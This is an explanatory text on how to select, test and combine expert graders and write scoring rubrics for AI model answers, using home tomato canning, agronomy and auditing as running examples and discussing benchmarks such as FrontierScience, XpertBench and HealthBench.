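Field trials take seasons and laboratory tests take months, so developers usually ask experts to judge whether an answer is right. Digital Green's reviewers in Bihar all had at least five years' experience. Years of experience are easy to count but don't guarantee good judgement, because someone can repeat a mistake for decades if nothing exposes it.

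### When experience leads to skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out two conditions that an expert must meet before anyone should trust her intuition. Her work must be regular enough that certain signs reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next, and she must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in professional judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick decisions were often excellent.

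Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that the nurses could recognise a dangerous infection in a baby before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so traders can't learn to predict prices from that information, however long they practise.

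Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. He says experts do better when they judge things rather than people, when the thing stays the same while they look at it, and when similar cases recur. It also helps if they get feedback, can break the problem into parts, and have tables or instruments to consult. Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges.

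Agriculture does well on this list, but the soil judge and the grain inspector assess something in front of them and don't have to predict next season's weather. Most professions include tasks of both kinds, so an expert can be excellent at one part of her job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Their example is a financial auditor who may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. The table applies the same idea to four experts who might grade a model's answers.

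| Expert | Suitable task | Unsuitable task | Why it is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Telling whether a cake is cooked through | Predicting how a recipe will turn out in strangers' ovens | She never sees those cakes |
| Canning specialist | Finding the tested process that matches a recipe | Judging an untested recipe by reading it | Illness is rare, so she would hardly ever learn that she was wrong |
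| Agronomist | Identifying a common weed | Choosing the best nitrogen rate for next season | He gets one noisy result a year, and none for the rates he didn't use |
| Sustainability auditor | Comparing reported emissions with fuel bills | Deciding whether a landowner would have felled a forest without payment | Nobody ever observes what would have happened |

A canning specialist's verdicts are reliable because she can consult laboratory results, which is one of Shanteau's favourable conditions. Even reading thousands of recipes would teach her little about which ones allow toxin to form. A developer should therefore ask her which tested process an answer matches, and treat her opinion of a recipe that matches none as a guess.

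People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true. An agronomist who always recommends plenty of nitrogen can be misled in a similar but less harmful way. His clients' harvests are good every year, which seems to confirm his advice, and he won't discover that half the fertiliser was wasted unless somebody tests a strip with less.

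Asking experts how sure they are isn't enough to measure how reliable they are. People feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. An auditor who reads three documents about a forest project may feel reassured because they agree perfectly, even though the same company wrote all three.

### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

An expert is consistent if she gives the same verdict when she judges the same answer again later. Experts agree if they give the same verdict as each other, and they are accurate if their verdicts match the ground truth. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) treats consistency and agreement as necessary for expertise in judging wine, but neither establishes accuracy.

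Experts can also be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In one study, expert livestock judges rated the breeding quality of pigs. A later review of research on expertise reports that each judge's own ratings were highly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.96, while the average correlation between judges was only 0.50. Each judge evidently had a stable method, but the methods differed. Some of the disagreement may reflect what each judge wanted from a pig rather than mistakes.

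If there is one true ranking of the pigs, this much disagreement limits how accurate the judges can be. When k judges have an average correlation of r with each other, their average correlation with the truth can be at most

√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k).

For r = 0.50, this maximum is 0.87 with two judges and 0.74 with ten, and it approaches 0.71 as more judges are added. There is no corresponding minimum, because ten judges who agree perfectly could all be ranking the pigs by something irrelevant, such as ear colour.

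Some judgements about pigs vary less. In *Assessing pig body language*, three groups of observers, one of them made up of animal protectionists, rated how playful, timid or aggressive pigs looked. The groups' ratings correlated at above 0.90, and when observers repeated their assessments, their new ratings correlated with their first at above 0.85. This agreement doesn't show that the pigs felt playful. Accuracy is easier to measure when judges estimate something physical. In *Accuracy and Repeatability of Several Subjective Live Animal Estimates of Beef Cattle*, Vitlo had judges estimate carcass traits of live animals, including the area of a loin muscle, which can be measured after slaughter.

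Inconsistency by itself makes an expert less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's verdicts, then tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Since it was built from the clinician's own verdicts, its advantage came from weighing the test scores the same way every time.

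An easy remedy is to ask an expert the same question twice and average her answers. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), cite an experiment in which averaging one person's two estimates improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 points for averaging estimates from two people. The method works better if the expert considers why her first answer might be wrong, or waits a few weeks, before answering again.

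### Rating an expert without an answer key

To measure accuracy directly, a developer needs questions with known answers. When there are none, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio offers a partial substitute. It divides how strongly an expert distinguishes between cases by how much she varies when she sees the same case again:

ratio = discrimination / inconsistency.

If she scores m answers n times each, with an average of x̄ᵢ for answer i and x̄ overall, then

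discrimination = n Σ(x̄ᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1), and inconsistency = ΣΣ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² / (m(n − 1)).

The table gives invented scores out of ten from three experts who each marked four canning answers twice. Answer 1 is dangerous and answer 4 is the best.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 7, 9 | 6.7 |
| Expert B | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 1.3 |
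| Expert C | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 92 |

Expert A's discrimination is 2 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 3, or 13.3, and her inconsistency is 8/4, or 2. Expert B's repeat scores are more consistent than A's, but his ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is low because he gives everything a five or a six. A grader who looks dependable only because he scores everything about the same therefore gets a low ratio.

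Expert C has by far the highest ratio and puts the answers in exactly the wrong order. Perhaps she rewards length, and the dangerous recipe is the longest. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge this weakness in *Criteria for performance evaluation*. A good expert will have a high ratio, but so will anyone who consistently tracks an irrelevant feature.

Weiss and colleagues tested the ratio on two tasks with known correct results. Twenty students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a cross on a mat from nine starting points. The researchers calculated the golfers' ratios only from how far each ball rolled, ignoring its direction and the location of the cross. The rankings by ratio and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers, so the ratio reflected a fair amount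 of skill.

A simpler method, ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer, did better on both tasks, with correlations with accuracy of 0.70 and 0.89. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the average is a good substitute for the truth when the group is reasonably good at the task. That is plausible for students doing sums, but an auditor who disagrees with the group about the value of a forest credit could be the only one who is right.

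The ratio also requires the expert to judge each case afresh the second time. An agronomist can mark a hundred short answers about herbicide doses and forget most of them within a month, but he will probably remember one that would have killed a client's crop, and may then repeat his first judgment instead of making a new one.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two canning specialists each accept or reject the same 100 answers. Both accept the same 80 and reject the same 5, so they agree on 85 per cent of the answers. The first specialist alone accepts 8 of the rest, and the second alone accepts the other 7.

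Most of that agreement could occur even if neither specialist read the answers. The first accepts 88 per cent of them and the second 87 per cent. If they handed out these verdicts at random, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 of the answers and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13, giving 78.1 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the measure used for the olympiad marks, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they cover. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

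κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31.

The same 85 per cent agreement would give a much higher kappa if the answers had been more evenly split between good and bad. With 45 joint acceptances, 40 joint rejections and the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement falls to about 50 per cent and kappa rises to 0.70. A low kappa can therefore mean that the graders are careless, or only that the sample contains few bad answers. This makes kappas from two different sets of answers hard to compare.

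The two specialists agreed on 85 of the 100 answers, but of the 20 that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 5. For a developer who wants to keep dangerous recipes away from users, this low overlap is more worrying than the overall agreement suggests. The specialists should review the 15 disputed answers together, since one may have noticed a missing acid that the other overlooked.

A hundred answers are also too few for a precise kappa. The standard error is roughly √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ), which is 0.16 here, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 0.63. Reporting kappa separately for different kinds of claim can also be useful, because experts who agree on doses may disagree about farming practices, as they did at Digital Green.

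### A pathologist checks a benchmark's labels

Two people can have a nearly perfect kappa because they received the same information. *AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,478 photographs for testing whether AI models can find and name plant diseases, pests and weeds. One trained annotator marked the affected areas in every photograph, and another repeated the work on 500 of them. They agreed on whether the photograph showed a disease or other target in 497 cases, a kappa of 0.98. But both had seen the target's name, and the second also had a sheet for each photograph that described the target's symptoms and indicated whether the plant was healthy, so the kappa mostly shows that both accepted what they had been told.

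They agreed less about where to draw the boxes around the affected areas, which the sheet didn't specify. Their F1, here a measure of how many boxes matched, was 0.755 at first. It rose to 0.789 after the researchers clarified when to mark individual spots rather than the whole leaf and had half the photographs annotated again.

For a more independent check, Alshehhi and colleagues recruited a plant pathologist with more than eight years' experience diagnosing diseases and pests. The pathologist looked at 300 photographs, each labelled with one name, and decided whether the named target was visible. The pathologist knew that some of the names were deliberately wrong, but not which ones.

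| Photograph and name | Total | Agreed with the benchmark | Disagreed | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a target, with the benchmark's own name for it | 159 | 130 | 25 | 4 |
| Shows a target, with a wrong name | 99 | 81 | 18 | 0 |
| Healthy plant, with the name of a disease | 42 | 38 | 4 | 0 |

The pathologist confirmed the benchmark's label on 130 of 159 photographs, or 82 per cent. Across all 300 photographs, excluding the four undecided cases, the kappa between the pathologist and the benchmark is about 0.68. That is respectable, but far below the 0.98 between two annotators who had seen the labels.

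The 25 disagreements are best treated as cases to investigate, since they do not prove that 18 per cent of the labels are wrong. The pathologist had only a photograph, while whoever first labelled the plant may have examined it in the field or sent a sample to a laboratory. The pathologist may also have been mistaken, and no second pathologist judged the same 300 photographs. If the pathologist is right in all 25 cases, a model that named every disease correctly would lose marks on about one photograph in six.

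The benchmark can still be useful for comparing models. Alshehhi and colleagues recalculated their results using only photographs on which the pathologist agreed with the benchmark. All 30 clear differences between versions of their model kept the same direction.

### What a majority vote adds

A developer can reduce individual mistakes by asking several experts and taking the majority verdict. Suppose three experts each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a mistake by one has no bearing on the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

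0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Three experts are therefore right about 90 per cent of the time, and five would be right 94 per cent of the time.

Experts in the same field have often read the same books and taken the same courses, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they instead follow the same manual on half the questions, and its verdicts are also right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896, or about 85 per cent of the time. This halves the gain over a single expert. If they always follow the manual, the second and third experts add nothing.

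On some questions, a majority vote is less reliable than a single expert. If each of three experts has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 35 per cent of the time. This could happen with a question about bottled lemon juice. Specialists who trained when "bottled" was a sufficient description might accept an answer that doesn't mention concentrate, and outvote the one colleague who has read the newer guidance.

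Majority voting also treats both kinds of mistake alike, although accepting a dangerous canning recipe is much worse than rejecting a good one. The developer could instead reject an answer if any of the three specialists objects. If the specialists are independent and each is right 80 per cent of the time, only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of dangerous recipes would pass, compared with about 10 per cent under majority voting, but only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of good recipes would pass. Shared training weakens this protection too. If the specialists follow the same manual on half the recipes, about 10 per cent of the dangerous ones pass even when a single objection is enough to reject a recipe.

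Experts can average their estimates of a quantity. If the best nitrogen rate is 170 kilograms per hectare and two agronomists suggest 140 and 210, they are wrong by 30 and 40 kilograms, but their average of 175 is wrong by only 5. The average is closer because one estimate is too low and the other too high. If they suggest 190 and 210, the average is wrong by 30 kilograms, which is no better, on average, than picking one of them at random. Experts who all learned to recommend generous rates will tend to overestimate, and their close agreement may make the average look more trustworthy than it is.

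### Questioning experts in a group

Experts can learn from each other in open discussion, but junior members often defer to senior ones. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups had to choose the best of several job candidates, with the relevant information divided among the members. Before the discussion, 11 per cent of people picked the right candidate. Afterwards, 67 per cent did so in groups that had first practised critical debate, compared with 22 per cent in groups that had practised reaching a consensus.

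Structured elicitation is a procedure that lets a group benefit from discussion without letting the loudest or most senior person decide. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, used it in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts on subjects such as weeds, plant and animal health, frogs and medicine. They asked each group five to ten factual questions whose answers the organisers knew.

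Each expert first answered in private, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the truth lay between the limits. Everyone then saw all the estimates on a screen and discussed the differences with a facilitator, who let them clarify what the question meant and challenge each other's evidence. Each expert then gave a second estimate in private, and the researchers averaged the best guesses. Stating the limits before the best guess matters because people who start with a single number tend to stay too close to it. Wintle and colleagues note that ranges people are 90 per cent sure of typically contain the right answer half the time or less.

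Average accuracy improved after the discussion in all six workshops. The group's average was generally at least as accurate as the estimate of its most highly regarded member, and often much more so. The exception was one workshop where the most highly regarded person came second out of everyone and narrowly beat the average. In two workshops, half the participants saw the other estimates but didn't discuss them, though leaving these people out made no important difference to the results.

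Before answering the questions, the experts also predicted how well they and their colleagues would do. They rated people with long careers and many publications more highly, and their ratings of themselves closely matched the ratings they received, with a correlation of 0.85. This happened even in groups of near-strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the final round, the correlation between how highly experts were regarded and how accurate they were ranged from -0.12 to 0.47, and was not statistically significant in any workshop.

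Burgman and colleagues conclude that only a test can identify the accurate people, but the data are consistent with a weak link between status and accuracy. In five of the six final correlations, more highly regarded experts tended to be more accurate, and pooling all six gives a correlation of roughly 0.18, which is close to statistical significance. Each workshop also had so few questions that luck heavily affected people's accuracy scores, which would hide part of any real relationship. Still, a developer who chose graders by reputation alone would learn very little about how accurate they are.

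Once experts have taken a test, the developer can give the better ones more influence. Suppose one expert is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are each right 65 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, a simple majority is right only 85 per cent of the time, because the two weaker experts sometimes outvote the strong one. For yes-or-no verdicts, a standard weight for each expert's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the expert's accuracy. The strong expert's vote then has a weight of 2.9 and each of the others 0.6, so the strong expert always decides.

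These weights are only as reliable as the test. If ten experts are all right 80 per cent of the time and each answers ten questions, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one of them gets every question right by luck. The formula would give that person an infinite weight. Experts do differ, and when researchers randomly reshuffled answers within many real panels, they could not reproduce the differences in performance they had observed. But identifying the better experts reliably takes a longer test, and without one, equal weights are safer.

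The test also has to resemble the job. Burgman and colleagues suggest using unpublished results, or data from other places, so that the experts can't answer from memory. For canning, the developer could ask about a process that a laboratory has tested but not yet published, and for farming, about nitrogen trials in another county. A sustainability auditor can take a similar test on fuel bills and accounting rules. The test can't cover whether a landowner would have felled the forest, because there is no known answer to mark against.

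## Writing a scoring guide for open-ended answers

Even a canning specialist who has proved reliable can't mark every answer when a developer has thousands. She can write down what she looks for in a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry points, so that other people can apply her judgement when she isn't there.

Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail in rubrics. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, such as 7 out of 10 for a canning recipe. An analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each quality, such as safety and clarity. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the recipe tells the cook to add acid to each jar. Two graders who give the same recipe 5 and 7 overall may struggle to say why, but with yes-or-no questions they can find the criterion on which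 they differ.

### FrontierScience, XpertBench and HealthBench

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of science problems from OpenAI. It reports that 45 scientists wrote the research problems, each of which should take a researcher at least three to five hours. Each problem has a 10-point rubric, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least seven points. In one chemistry rubric, an answer gets a point for explaining that the traditional way of making a ring-shaped molecule gives chemists little control over certain positions in the ring. An answer that mentions other limitations of the method gets half a point. Without the half-point rule, each grader would have to decide how much credit a vaguer answer deserves.

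At least two experts besides the writer reviewed each research problem and its rubric. If the writer and a reviewer could not agree, they dropped the problem.

ByteDance's XpertBench covers professional work in fields such as finance, law and education. An expert supplies a task and a reference answer, a language model drafts the criteria, and an expert rewrites them (*Xpertbench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Each criterion must cover one requirement, name the content the answer should contain, and be simple to judge as true or false. The expert labels it essential, important or optional and gives it a weight from 1 to 10. Another expert in the same field then reviews every criterion, and senior experts spot-check about 30 per cent of the tasks.

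HealthBench applies rubrics to conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that HealthBench's developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries and that physicians created the rubrics.

| | FrontierScience, research set | XpertBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 published problems | 1,346 tasks | 5,000 conversations |
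| Who writes the criteria | Scientists | A model drafts, experts rewrite | Physicians |
| Structure | 10 points per problem | Mostly 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints, 17 on average | Criteria under five headings |
| Main result | Seven points count as success | Weighted share of checkpoints met | Average score, with worst-case performance as a further check |

The percentages from these benchmarks mean different things. A model that earned six points on every FrontierScience problem would have a success rate of zero, although it had collected 60 per cent of the points. XpertBench calculates

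score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of checkpoint i, and xᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The best model in *Xpertbench* scored 66 per cent. The paper calls this a success rate, but the formula gives an average share of the available credit, so the model did not necessarily complete two-thirds of the tasks.

The formula doesn't include the label "essential". Suppose a task has one essential checkpoint with the maximum weight of 10 and sixteen others with an average weight of 5. An answer that fails only the essential one still scores 80/90, or 89 per cent. HealthBench's results suggest that averages hide this kind of failure in medicine too. The best models doubled their average score within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower and that behaviour in emergencies remained unreliable.

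XpertBench's reviewers excluded tasks that depended on subjective preference, and FrontierScience dropped problems on which experts could not agree. These benchmarks are therefore a better guide to grading canning recipes, where specialists mostly accept the same tests, than to grading claims of carbon neutrality.

### A rubric for canned tomatoes

Suppose a developer wants to grade answers to the question "How do I can tomatoes at home?" The specialist takes the amounts of acid from the older *Sorting Out Tomato Canning Directions* and checks which acids are permitted in the current notices from the National Center for Home Food Preservation. She can use two sources for processing times and jar handling: Clemson HGIC's *Canning Tomatoes Activity*, a lesson adapted from the centre's material, and UC ANR's *Whole Tomatoes Packed in Water* (2025).

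Her first draft might look like the table below. The last column shows the marks for an answer that gives careful instructions for pints of whole tomatoes in water but never mentions acid.

| Criterion | Points | Answer without acid |
|---|---|---|
| Acid: each quart gets 2 tablespoons of bottled lemon juice from concentrate, ½ teaspoon of citric acid or 4 tablespoons of 5 per cent vinegar, and each pint half as much | 1 | 0 |
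| Time: the processing time is correct | 2 | 2 |
| Altitude: the answer gives longer times for higher altitudes | 2 | 2 |
| Jars: the cook fills hot jars and leaves half an inch at the top | 1 | 1 |
| Jars: they cool undisturbed for 12 to 24 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Jars: the cook checks the seals and refrigerates any unsealed jar | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity: the steps are in the order in which the cook does them | 1 | 1 |
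| Clarity: every amount has a unit and a jar size | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

The answer scores 90 per cent and would easily pass a seven-point threshold, but a cook who followed it could produce jars in which botulinum toxin forms.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, recommend a check that exposes this problem before anyone uses the rubric. The developer takes a good answer, removes something essential and marks both versions. If the scores are close, the points are in the wrong places. They also calculate how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. When all the weights are positive, this is

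1 − w / Σ wᵢ,

where w is the smallest weight of any core criterion. The draft gives 1 − 1/10, or 0.90. Across 60 rubrics that experts had written for two AI benchmarks, the average was 0.95.

Long rubrics partly explain that figure, since an answer that fails one of 20 equally weighted criteria loses only 5 per cent of the marks. But Aich and colleagues also found that, of the 48 rubrics whose order of weights they could score, 10 tended to put more weight on less essential criteria. The canning draft has the same problem, because it gives clarity two points and acid one.

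For each task, five simulated experts, whose profiles GPT-5.5 had written, judged what was essential. The result therefore shows only that people and simulated experts disagreed about the weights in those 10 rubrics, not that the people were wrong. The mistake in the canning draft is clear without a panel.

### Weights and gates

The specialist could fix the draft by giving acid more points. If the other criteria still add up to nine, acid needs at least four points for an answer that omits it to score below 70 per cent, since 9/13 is 69 per cent. This works for one criterion, but at most three can each carry more than 30 per cent of the points, so weighting can't make every item on a long list essential. An answer that omits the acid would also still count as 69 per cent in the model's average.

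A gate avoids both problems. The grader first checks the gate and gives the answer zero if it fails, whatever its other points:

score = g × Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where g is 1 if the answer passes every gate and 0 otherwise. With a gate on acid, the answer in the table falls from 90 per cent to zero. Consider one model that always forgets to say how long the jars should cool and another that always forgets the acid. Both score 90 per cent by addition, but with the gate the first keeps its 90 and the second gets nothing.

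Processing time needs a gate as well, because without one, an otherwise perfect answer that tells the cook to boil the jars for ten minutes would lose only two points.

Too many gates would also cause good answers to be rejected, because graders sometimes make mistakes. If they wrongly fail 3 per cent of good answers at each gate, and the mistakes are independent, two gates reject about 6 per cent of good answers and ten gates reject about 26 per cent. A gate therefore suits a requirement that graders can check reliably and whose failure could do serious harm, whatever else the answer gets right. An answer that leaves out an instruction about cooling the jars should lose points but not get a zero.

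The specialist also has to state which answers a gate applies to. UC ANR (2025) tells cooks to acidify tomatoes even for pressure canning, but a grader might excuse a pressure-canning recipe from the acid requirement because cooks use pressure canners for low-acid food. Pressure canning doesn't always kill more bacteria than boiling water does. *Acidifying Tomatoes When Canning* (National Center for Home Food Preservation, 2013) gives the example of pint jars of peaches, for which 10 minutes at 5 pounds of pressure kills about as many bacteria as 20 minutes in boiling water.

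Some tested tomato recipes, such as spaghetti sauce with meat, are safe without added acid because laboratories developed them as low-acid foods, with longer times in a pressure canner. A gate that failed every tomato recipe without added acid would reject them, so the specialist can limit the gate to whole, crushed or juiced tomatoes.

Testing the gate on real answers may reveal another gap. Suppose a chatbot recommends two tablespoons of lemon juice per quart, "or less if you find it too sour". A hurried grader might pass this answer because it includes the right amount. *Sorting Out Tomato Canning Directions* allows the cook to add sugar but not to reduce the acid. The gate should fail any answer that presents the acid as optional or adjustable.

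### Criteria that graders cannot check

The draft's criterion "the processing time is correct" is also weak. A grader who doesn't know the time can't apply it without looking it up, and two graders who use different sources may reach different verdicts.

Aich and colleagues call such criteria ungrounded. This is one of nine faults in their guide, which they based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. A criterion is ungrounded if it gives no expected value to compare with, if it demands a check without limits, such as "all facts are true", or if it relies on a measurement without specifying the standard. Their example of the last kind is "exactly 20 pages", because the page count depends on the font and margins. The table gives a canning example of each kind, with a repair.

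| What is missing | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| An expected value | The processing time is correct. | For pints of whole tomatoes in water, in a boiling-water canner, the time is 40 minutes up to 1,000 feet, 45 up to 3,000, 50 up to 6,000 and 55 above that. |
| A limit to the check | All facts are true. | No claim about acid, time, altitude, headspace or cooling contradicts the National Center's current instructions. One contradiction fails the criterion. If other sources disagree, the centre's instructions decide. |
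| A measurement standard | Any vinegar has an acidity of 5. | The recipe specifies vinegar labelled "5 per cent acidity". |

The repaired time criterion covers only one way of packing the jars, so the full rubric needs a row for each method. In Ohio State University Extension's pressure-canner table, whole tomatoes need 10 minutes if packed in water and 25 if packed in juice or without added liquid.

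A grader applying "all facts are true" would have no obvious place to stop checking. The answer might say that tomatoes come from South America or that home canning saves money, but neither claim affects whether the jar is safe. The repaired criterion specifies which claims to check, where to check them and how many errors to allow. It must also name the deciding source, because respectable sources conflict. An undated leaflet, UC ANR's *Canning Tomatoes?*, recommends two teaspoons of lemon juice per quart, a third of the amount in the rubric, and only a quarter of the rubric's amount of vinegar. A grader who found that leaflet first could pass an answer that fails the National Center's standard.

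"An acidity of 5" is ambiguous because it could refer to a percentage or to pH. The National Center for Home Food Preservation warns that vinegar with a pH of 5.0 is not the same as 5 per cent vinegar. A pH of 5.0 is above the 4.6 cut-off for high-acid food, which means it is not acidic enough.

Subjective wording causes similar disagreements. If the draft had said "the answer is clear", one grader might have rewarded short sentences and another a friendly tone. The two clarity criteria in the table avoid this by describing things a grader can see. However, a recipe could meet both and still confuse a beginner.

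Asking a language model to look for such faults is a poor substitute for asking a second expert. Aich and colleagues planted one type of fault at a time in 60 expert-written rubrics, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 57 per cent of the time. It never correctly identified the rubrics with ungrounded criteria, and it recognised only 18 per cent of the unaltered rubrics as sound. A statistical model that used measurements of the rubrics named 75 per cent of the planted faults, but it also used measurements of each rubric from before the fault was added. A developer who has just written a faulty rubric has no sound version to measure.

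### Good answers that the author did not foresee

Precise criteria make graders more consistent, but they can also make every grader mark down a good answer because it does something that whoever wrote them didn't think of. Suppose the specialist had written "the cook boils the jars in a boiling-water canner". An answer that recommends an atmospheric steam canner, which surrounds the jars with steam instead of covering them with water, would lose the point. Yet the National Center for Home Food Preservation considers this method safe for tomatoes if the cook follows tested recipes and the guidelines for steam canning.

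The specialist can reduce the problem by writing criteria about goals. "The cook heats the jars by a method that the centre accepts for this recipe" covers boiling water, steam, pressure and any method the centre approves later, but the grader has to find out what the centre accepts. A broader criterion, such as "the jars are safe", would cover every good answer, but graders would have to do all the expert work themselves.

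How specific the scoring guide should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A broad goal is enough for the order of the steps. The specialist should keep the list of approved options for acid, even though it could exclude a safe alternative that nobody has tested.

She can also revise the rubric after reading real answers. If several mention steam canners, she looks up the method and changes the criterion, then has graders mark the earlier answers again so that all the scores follow the same rules. However, a developer who sees how its own model answers could adjust the points to favour it. One protection is to revise the rubric on a practice set of answers and finalise it before anyone marks the answers that count.

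### What people add to a model's rubric

A model can draft a rubric in seconds without a specialist. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested what such a rubric would miss. An AI agent wrote abstracts for research papers or turned data into charts, and people then worked with it to improve the results. They could message the agent, edit the work directly, change the plan and correct the criteria. After each round, a language model turned their changes into new or revised criteria.

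The researchers then scored the agent's first attempts, from before anyone had helped, against different rubrics.

| Rubric | Average score, writing | Average score, charts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model alone | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Revised through work with people | 82.3% | 66.4% |

The writing scored almost full marks under the model's own rubrics, although people went on to revise it. When people helped with the rubrics, they added requirements that the first attempts did not meet, which lowered the scores by 16 points for writing and 22 for charts.

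Adding absurd criteria would also lower scores, so a lower score alone doesn't mean a rubric is better. Here the new criteria came from changes people wanted, but they wanted those changes after seeing these same first attempts, so the attempts were likely to score badly. The comparison is good evidence that the model's rubrics had gaps, but weaker evidence of how well the revised rubrics would grade new answers.

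People also wrote rubrics without the agent. For writing, these caught about as many failures as the revised rubrics, but for charts the revised rubrics caught 17.9 per cent more. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from who wrote the rubrics. Computer science doctoral students wrote those for abstracts, while the people who wrote those for charts may have had less training and motivation for the task. The format may also have mattered, because each person wrote one general rubric for all tasks of the same kind, while the revised rubrics were specific to each task.

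Some of the criteria people added reflected personal taste. About 30 per cent of the criteria in the revised rubrics did not appear in most other people's rubrics for the same task. For example, one expert liked numbered points and another avoided them. Such preferences are useful in an assistant that works for one person, but a shared rubric should usually leave them out. A canning recipe that uses vinegar correctly should not lose a point because one specialist prefers the flavour with citric acid.

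### Comparing answers side by side

Experts can also judge answers without a rubric by reading two and choosing the better one. Digital Green's agronomists compared answers this way and preferred the fine-tuned model's on 203 of 308 questions. This method lets experts reward a good idea that nobody had listed in a rubric, and they don't have to decide whether an answer deserves a seven or an eight.

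Comparing every pair takes a lot of work. Twenty answers to one question make 20 × 19 / 2, or 190 pairs. A common shortcut, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Digital Green's result would make the fine-tuned model about 1.9 times as strong as the original (203/105). If the original were twice as strong as a third model, the formula would predict that agronomists prefer the fine-tuned model to the third about 79 per cent of the time, without anyone comparing those two. The prediction assumes that all the experts want roughly the same thing from an answer. If some value brevity and others detail, a single strength number for each model can't represent both preferences.

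Comparisons can also improve a rubric. Suppose two canning answers each earn all 10 points, but the specialist consistently prefers one, explaining that it has the cook put the acid in the empty jars before filling them. *Sorting Out Tomato Canning Directions* recommends this order so that every jar gets its acid. The specialist can add a criterion for this step, which graders can apply even if they would never have noticed the difference.

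A comparison shows only which of two answers is better, so it can't replace the pass/fail checks. If both answers omit the acid, one will still be rated higher. The developer should have graders check acid and processing time first, and send the specialist only pairs in which both answers passed.

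## Using a language model as the grader, and testing that grader

A language model can apply the canning specialist's rubric to ten thousand answers. The developer gives the model the question, the answer and one criterion, such as whether every jar gets enough acid, and asks for a yes or no with a reason. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe software for this in *Autorubric*. In one experiment they paid about $130 for 5,586 verdicts, or just over two cents each. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, so experts have to test the grader before anyone relies on it.

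### Testing the grader on a sample

Suppose the developer picks 300 canning answers and has two specialists grade them independently against the rubric. The specialists don't know which model wrote each answer, and they don't see the model grader's verdicts because they might defer to it. They then settle their differences, and the developer tests the model grader against the grades they agreed on.

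The sample has to contain enough bad answers. If only five of the 300 leave out the acid, a grader that normally catches 55 per cent of such answers would still catch all five about one time in 20. The developer can add bad answers by deleting the acid from good ones, although a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

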